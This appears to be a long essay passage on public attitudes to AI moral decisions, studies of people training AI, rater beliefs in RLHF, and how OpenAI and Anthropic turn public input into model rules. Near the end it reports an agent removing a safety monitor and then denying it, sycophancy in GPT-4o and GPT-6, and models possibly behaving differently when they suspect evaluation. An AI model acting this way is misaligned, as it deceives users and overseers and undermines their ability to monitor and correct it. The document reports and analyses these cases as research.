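In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz asked people to judge an agent who could either let four people die or sacrifice one person to save them. Across three studies, people blamed a human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When the robot looked more human, their judgments were closer to those they made of a person. Because all the earlier studies had been American, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found similar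 patterns of blame in both countries. If these results are right, people would be disappointed in a robot that perfectly copied a person's reluctance to do harm.

People do not always want robots to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably when it saved one innocent victim of an accident than when it saved the two people who had caused it.

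People may also object to a machine making such decisions at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray told 242 Americans and Canadians that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car. Participants rated the acceptability of this on a five-point scale, giving the human 4.33 and the program 2.80, a very large difference (1.60 standard deviations). Other studies in the paper found the same aversion in medicine and the military, even when the machine's decision turned out well. The aversion weakened when the machine only advised a human, or when the researchers made the machine's superior expertise especially obvious.

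Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, got a different result by asking about decisions a driver had already made. Participants in several countries rated 15 crashes in which a driver had hit one group of people to spare another. Some read that the driver was human and others that it was an AI. The ratings showed no bias against the AI, but a bias appeared when Caro-Burnett and Kaneko asked directly whether an AI should be allowed to make ethical decisions. Part of this bias seems to have come from participants' sense of what society thinks, since they answered differently when told to set other people's views aside.

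The two papers are compatible. Marta could be uneasy about software deciding who lives and still think it chose correctly in a particular crash she reads about. A developer would need to reassure her about letting software decide, but would have no reason to give the car different rules from a good human driver's.

The evidence on blame is harder to reconcile. In three studies, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, to the same extent. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews earlier work, including some studies in which people judged AI agents less harshly than humans and others in which they blamed them as much or more. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavorable decision thought it fairer when it came from an AI.

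Some of the disagreement must come from differences in the questions asked. Blame is also an indirect measure of what people want, because someone may see no point in blaming a machine and still want it to act differently. The finding about robots that do nothing has held up in several studies by overlapping teams, but it concerns one kind of dilemma. There is much stronger evidence that people are uncomfortable with machines being in charge than that they want machines to make different choices.

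How AI is introduced can also affect how people judge its decisions. In a second experiment, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko had some participants vote in a fictional referendum on letting AI make ethical decisions, which the AI side always won, and told others that the government had simply decided to allow it. Among people who opposed the idea, the vote raised their ratings of the AI's decisions and the announcement lowered them, even though the AI made the same kinds of decisions in both cases.

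### Choices that people know will train an AI

People who want machines to act differently from themselves may change their behavior when they know a machine is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer but also costs the second player money.

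In the first experiment, 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6. They were told that half the offers came from an AI and half from other participants. About half the people also learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did (p = .01), but the two groups did not differ on fair offers.

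People who rejected unfair offers while training an AI might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, Treiman and colleagues told one group in their second experiment, which had 335 participants, that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who were not training anything (p < .001).

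Participants gave up very little money. They received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Unlike the control group, the trainers also saw a picture of a webcam in every round. The picture was meant to remind them about the training, but it may also have made them feel watched. A control group with the same picture and no training would separate the two effects.

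*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same shift in a larger set of five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants later played again after learning that their choices would no longer train anything, and those who had trained an AI kept up their new behavior. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. If so, the training had changed the preferences it was supposed to record.

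In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to offers, including, for some participants, their own. If one of those participants wanted money, she should accept $2, because she would get the $2 and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that they relied more on intuition than deliberation. But a person could also deliberate and decide that a fair AI is worth the loss, so a rejection alone does not show whether she relied on intuition or deliberation.

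Whether the other player is a person or an AI may also matter, but the results conflict. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments treated offers from the AI and from people alike. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes a 2026 study in which people were significantly more likely to accept 10 cents out of a dollar when they believed the offer came from an AI. Treiman and colleagues showed human partners only as anonymous outlines, which may have made them seem hardly more human than the AI.

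These experiments weaken one of the main arguments for learning from behavior, that people going about their lives have no reason to perform for an observer. A choice that trains a machine affects both what happens now and what the machine learns. Suppose Marta would give up up to $2 to avoid rewarding a greedy offer, so she normally accepts one that gives her $3. If teaching an AI to be fair is worth another $2 to her, she rejects the $3 when her choice trains one. A program that doesn't account for her wish to teach will infer that she would give up more than $3 to punish greed, and will wrongly predict that she rejects the same offer from a stranger when no machine is learning.

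Jeon and colleagues' formula treats everything a person does toward a robot as a choice, so it could in principle include the lesson a person means to teach. But the program would need information about what people think they are teaching it. Treiman's participants never learned how the AI would use their answers, so two people who rejected the same offer may have meant to teach it different things.

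Treiman and colleagues regard this shift in behavior as a problem for algorithms that try to learn people's preferences without bias. It is a problem for predicting what people will do, but the altered behavior could be the better evidence for choosing which values an AI should follow. Suppose Marta slows down near a school because she knows that a fleet of cars is learning from her. Her new speed may be a good guide to how she wants the fleet to drive, even though it is a poor guide to how she drives on other days.

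People who know they are training a machine can also teach it things that nobody should want it to learn. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to write racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### What raters believe the machine can do

Someone who rates a machine's behavior may also be guessing at its abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two video clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge.

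Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the value of what the clip shows with the value the rater expects, given how she thinks the car will drive. Suppose the cliff road saves time worth 2 points and a crash loses 40. If Marta thinks the car would crash on 2% of trips, the cliff road is ahead by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, and she prefers it with probability 0.77. If she thinks it would crash on 10% of trips, the cliff road is behind by 2 points and the probability is 0.12. She values time and safety the same in both cases, but a reward model that ignored her beliefs would infer two different sets of values.

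To see whether real raters behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for caution than those who had seen the good driving (p = .015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

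Of the 259 people recruited, the analysis covered only 46 per group, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. A crash video might make people more nervous about driving in general, rather than about this car. Dandekar and colleagues point out that the people who saw it wrote more critically about the car's skills, but anyone who has just watched a crash is likely to mention safety.

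They also simulated the consequences for training. An agent had to cross a grid with a goal and some cliffs, and in some runs a share of its moves were random. When none were random, a simulated rater who knew this trained the agent to an average score of 7.9, while one who assumed 10% were random trained it to 3.5. When half were random, a rater who knew this got −7.4, while one who assumed none were got −8.5. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but when 10% of moves were random, the rater who assumed none were did better.

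Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them typical examples of its current behavior. The examples have to be representative, since a company could get the ratings it wanted by hiding the failures.

The same problem could affect ratings of chatbots. A rater who thinks a model is unreliable on medical questions may prefer that it refuse to discuss a drug dose, and her rating will be out of date once the model improves. Some of the standards people seem to apply to machines may also reflect guesses about their competence, which would fit Bigman and Gray's finding that people were more accepting of machines whose expertise was obvious.

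### Watching the same people in three roles

In most of these studies, each person had only one role, as a buyer, a judge or a trainer. To find out whether people want machines to act as they themselves do, researchers would have to observe the same people acting, judging a machine and knowingly training one.

Participants could attend three sessions a few weeks apart and face the same 30 decisions about other people's bonuses in each. One decision, for example, could be whether to let three strangers lose $2 each or take $2 from a fourth stranger instead. As actors, participants would decide for real money, with no mention of AI. As judges, they would watch a program make each decision, then say what it should have done. As trainers, they would decide for real money again, knowing that a system trained on their answers would make such decisions for later participants.

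People who judge a machine's decisions should also judge a person who made the same decisions, and the machine's programmers. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, surveyed 1,002 Americans to see whether people judge an AI differently when reminded that humans designed it, and whether they hold the designers to yet another standard. If they do, "What should the machine do?" and "What should its programmers make it do?" are separate questions, and a developer needs to know which one people answered.

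Training a machine can form habits that affect how people later act themselves, so half of the participants should act before they train and half afterwards. A comparison group should act twice without training anything. To test whether trainers' beliefs about the machine affect their choices, the researchers could use two systems, one that often makes mistakes and one that rarely does, and truthfully tell each trainer which one she will train. Comparing each participant's choices in the two roles reduces the number of participants needed. If 15% switched toward an option when they became trainers and 5% switched away from it, about 155 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

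If people train a machine to do what they did themselves, developers can learn from ordinary behavior. If people instead train it to follow their moral judgments, developers should tell them when a machine is learning from their choices, and give those choices more weight than ones people made without knowing this. If people's training differs from their own behavior only when the system is prone to errors, they want the same conduct from a machine as from themselves but doubt that it can manage it.

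A last set of decisions would repeat Bonnefon's comparison with the participants' own bonuses at risk. Each participant would choose one rule for everybody's agent and a setting for her own, and the researchers would carry out one of the two choices at random. Participants who voted for the rule that saves the most money overall, but set their own agent to protect its owner, would have revealed both preferences. The developer would then have to decide whether the agent works for its owner or for everyone it affects.

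## How AI developers turn public input and user feedback into rules

An AI agent's owner, the company whose product it runs in and strangers affected by its actions may want different things from it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make GPT and Claude, explain in their behavior specifications what a model should do in these cases. Both companies have asked the public to help with the rules, but their own staff decide which of the public's answers become rules.

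### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can change the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity apply unless somebody explicitly asks for something else. Guidelines on matters such as tone are weaker, and the model can depart from them when somebody only hints at wanting something else.

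These levels also determine which evidence of a person's preferences counts. Suppose Marta writes short, joking messages to GPT and seems happiest when it agrees with her politics. GPT may infer that she would like short, joking replies. It should not infer that she wants one-sided answers about politics, although it can argue one side if she asks it to. Neither her behavior nor her requests can change a hard rule. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of October 29, 2026 keeps this distinction between inferred and stated preferences. It drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow people's preferences, but GPT may not give up objectivity because of what it thinks they want to hear.

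Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from departments such as research, safety, policy and legal approve the final text. Proposals come from public criticism, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy and new products. In 2025, OpenAI added a survey.

### A thousand people and a model that applied the rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged chatbot responses. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Each request came with four responses. OpenAI had generated three to represent different opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking.

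The participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

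If the 80% is the share of response pairs on which the rankings agreed, it is well above the 50% expected from two random rankings. It does not show that 80% of people approve of the Spec, because participants judged individual cases, and someone can like most of the answers a rule produces and still reject the rule.

The model may also have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Its earlier training used data on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If it still agreed with participants 78% of the time, the written rules would explain very little of the match.

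### From disagreements to new rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them and suggested new wording. The ranking model then applied the new wording, and OpenAI selected the suggestions that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported the changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. However, a researcher could not read answers from millions of people.

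The proposals then went to internal review. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. It was also less likely to accept a change the higher the rule's level of authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, lists three outcomes:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
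| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, even about a specific politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and safeguards first |

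Under the adopted wording, GPT can write a speech praising a mayor to the whole city, but it should not write a version designed to exploit the worries of single mothers in one suburb. Many participants wanted more tailoring than OpenAI would allow, and a large share supported allowing erotica. In these cases, OpenAI adopted only the change that required the smallest concession.

OpenAI's reason for this was that participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Participants who ranked an erotic story first were probably imagining an adult who had asked for it. Nobody had asked them to consider children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Similarly, one tailored political message may look harmless to someone who isn't considering the effect of ten million.

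That is a good reason to doubt the participants' answers and to ask them again. OpenAI could have described the risks to the same people and let them choose among a permissive rule, a strict one and a permissive one with age checks. It didn't do this or show them its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have come to agree with the company. OpenAI lists this among the study's limits, along with the small sample and the influence of its own choice of requests. It also worries that people may not see the process as legitimate because its many automated steps are hard to interpret.

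### The reasons behind the rankings

In a later round of the research, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) studied why people had ranked the answers as they did. They used criteria that the original participants had rated from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). Participants could also write their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Each criterion applies to only one request, so a question about politics and a question about religion would have separate lists.

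Some of the listed criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. A ranking alone would not have shown this conflict.

To score a response on the full list, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets and divide by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes

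mean rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people gave a criterion an average of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. But only its author rated a criterion that a participant had written, so one person who gave their own idea a 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. One enthusiast can therefore outweigh 16 people with a milder view.

A shorter version of the data tries to avoid this by keeping up to four highly rated criteria per request that are supposed to be compatible, but they aren't always. One parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The four criteria included keeping a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is hard to see how a response could fully do both, although both GPT-5 models in the example got credit for doing so.

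Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. These participants ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs.

The researchers also scored GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, both released in 2025. All the models scored well above 50%, and an internal version that complied more readily with harmful requests scored lowest. OpenAI presents these scores as a way to diagnose a model's behavior, not as a target, since a higher score might only mean that a model's answers reflect the prejudices of 1,000 people. The criteria are most useful to someone writing a rule, who can see what participants wanted and remove the indefensible parts.

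### Reflection in the October 2026 Model Spec

The October revision reorganizes the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made this change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

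OpenAI has a new answer to which version of a person's wishes GPT should follow, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or to a chance to think. It can raise those points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. OpenAI doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what somebody really wants.

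The Spec uses the example of an angry email. If Marta dictates one for her sister at midnight, GPT can ask whether she would rather look at it again in the morning. If she says no, GPT should not quietly save it as a draft on the grounds that she would want that if she were calmer. This approach accepts that people can be wrong about what they want, which is the main argument for correcting their preferences, but it leaves the correction to them. GPT would tell Yudkowsky's Fred that the diamond is in box B, but would still give him box A if he insisted.

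Mowshowitz thinks the revision mostly resembles the previous version and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in a document meant to guide judgment. Most readers would agree that GPT should mention the risks of an angry email, but it is harder to say how often GPT should ask before its questions become a way of wearing the user down.

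Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Where users' clicks come in

The Model Spec does not state how much a thumbs-up counts in training. OpenAI describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out training recipes because these may change while the desired behavior stays the same. The company has promised to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them, but the promise does not specify how it measures benefit.

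The omission matters because a feedback signal can change a model's behavior without anyone changing a rule. *SpecEval* (2025), which compares models with their developers' published rules, cites as an example the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users even though OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited it.

Flattery was still a problem 18 months later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 to make the model's language less flattering for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan.

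### Anthropic's public constitution

In its main experiment with public input, Anthropic asked people for general rules, the opposite of OpenAI's approach. For this 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person.

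Polis sorted the voters into two groups by their patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept statements that had broad support in both. They left out one statement that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the groups disagreed on both. They then rewrote the remaining statements as instructions for choosing between two responses. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had already written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

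Anthropic trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including disability and physical appearance.

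This shows that a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less capable. It shows less about how to settle disputes, because the method removed the statements people disagreed about. People readily approve a rule such as "be objective", but the rule doesn't specify what objectivity requires when somebody asks a model about abortion.

This research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the research.

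### Immediate wishes and wellbeing in Claude's constitution

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long explanation of the character and judgment the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a person wants right now, the goal behind the request, the unstated standards a good answer should meet, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, for example, Claude should mention any others it notices, since the programmer presumably wants a program that works. If the programmer wants a fix Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should respect that choice.

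Anthropic explicitly rejects engagement as a goal. It wants people to return to Claude only because Claude makes their lives better, as a trusted friend does. It applies reflective endorsement most directly to dependence, by considering whether a person would approve of relying on Claude if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming and may be content to keep relying on Claude, but if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should help them learn. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

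The constitution also warns against moralizing and paternalism, so its guidance on Marta's email would probably be close to OpenAI's. The documents differ more in their approach. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

Neither company can observe what a user would endorse on reflection, so the model has to predict it during the conversation. Training may not make those predictions accurate, since the reward model that Sharma's team tested did not penalize disempowering answers.

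The two companies' documents assign the signals these roles:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the rules | Staff, who consider survey results and public criticism | Staff, who consider outside comments; a public vote supplied one principle in 2024 |
| What adjusts conduct within them | Instructions from developers and users, and their apparent preferences about style | Instructions from businesses and users, and Claude's judgment of their goals and wellbeing |
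| What overrules the rest | Hard rules | A few absolute prohibitions; otherwise human oversight of AI comes first, then ethics |

At both companies, a stated preference has the most influence when a user gives it as an instruction, and much less when the public gives it as an opinion about the rules. People who don't use chatbots can fill in a feedback form, but they have no vote on what either company's model is allowed to do to them.

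### Whether models act on the values they state

A model can describe its developer's values accurately and still act on others. Chiu and colleagues built a test for this in 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test covers 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. Researchers first ask a model which value matters more in every possible pair, and rank the values by how often the model picks them. Then they give the model thousands of dilemmas in which it has to choose between two actions that serve different values, and rank the values again based on its choices. Chiu and colleagues found that the two rankings often differed.

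The usual measure of how well they match is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values, and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. Suppose that, when asked, a model ranks truthfulness first, privacy second, care third and creativity fourth, but its choices reverse the first two. Those two values each differ by one place, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

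Mahajan and colleagues repeated the test on 24 models in January 2026 and varied the answers a model could give. The models included Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 (spring 2025), so the results predate GPT-6 and the other leading models of late 2026.

| When asked about values | In the dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Had to pick one | Had to pick one | Varied widely; about 0.2 for the largest Llama 3.1 |
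| Could say "equal" or "depends" | Had to pick one | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 |
| Could say "equal" or "depends" | Could say "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For the largest Llama 3.1, this means that a typical value went from about six places out of position to fewer than four, although the model had not changed. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so when models could answer neutrally instead of stating a weak preference, mainly strong preferences remained, and these matched the models' choices better. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, leaving too few choices to rank 16 values.

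People's answers also change when a survey offers a neutral option, but when a model is asked to rank two values, the neutral answer may be the best one. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, for example, depends on whether a patient is asking about her own test results or her neighbor's. If a model answers "depends" and then decides each case sensibly, there is no gap between its stated and revealed preferences. Forcing it to choose creates a general ranking it may never have had, and the researchers then blame it for departing from that ranking.

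Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of its priorities into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then matched their rankings slightly better, but many did worse, including all the Claude models tested. Developers therefore can't assume that a list of values at the top of a prompt will control what a model does.

As in Gu's study of language models, the "revealed" preferences here are judgments about cases. What an agent does while working is better evidence of its preferences. Constantin describes a case that OpenAI made public in October 2026, in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The mismatch between what the agent said and what it did was clear without surveying its values.

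Developers learn more by comparing a model's conduct with the written rules than with the model's description of itself, because the rules set out the values the model is meant to follow. In March 2026, OpenAI published test scenarios for this comparison, covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but notes that judging older models by recent rules slightly exaggerates the improvement.

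Such tests work only if a model behaves the same way when it suspects that nothing is at stake. The October Spec addresses this with a hard rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. OpenAI is asking its models to act the same way in hypothetical and real cases, which people have never managed to do. To find out whether GPT follows the rule, OpenAI would have to compare GPT's behavior in tests with records of the same kinds of task in ordinary use.
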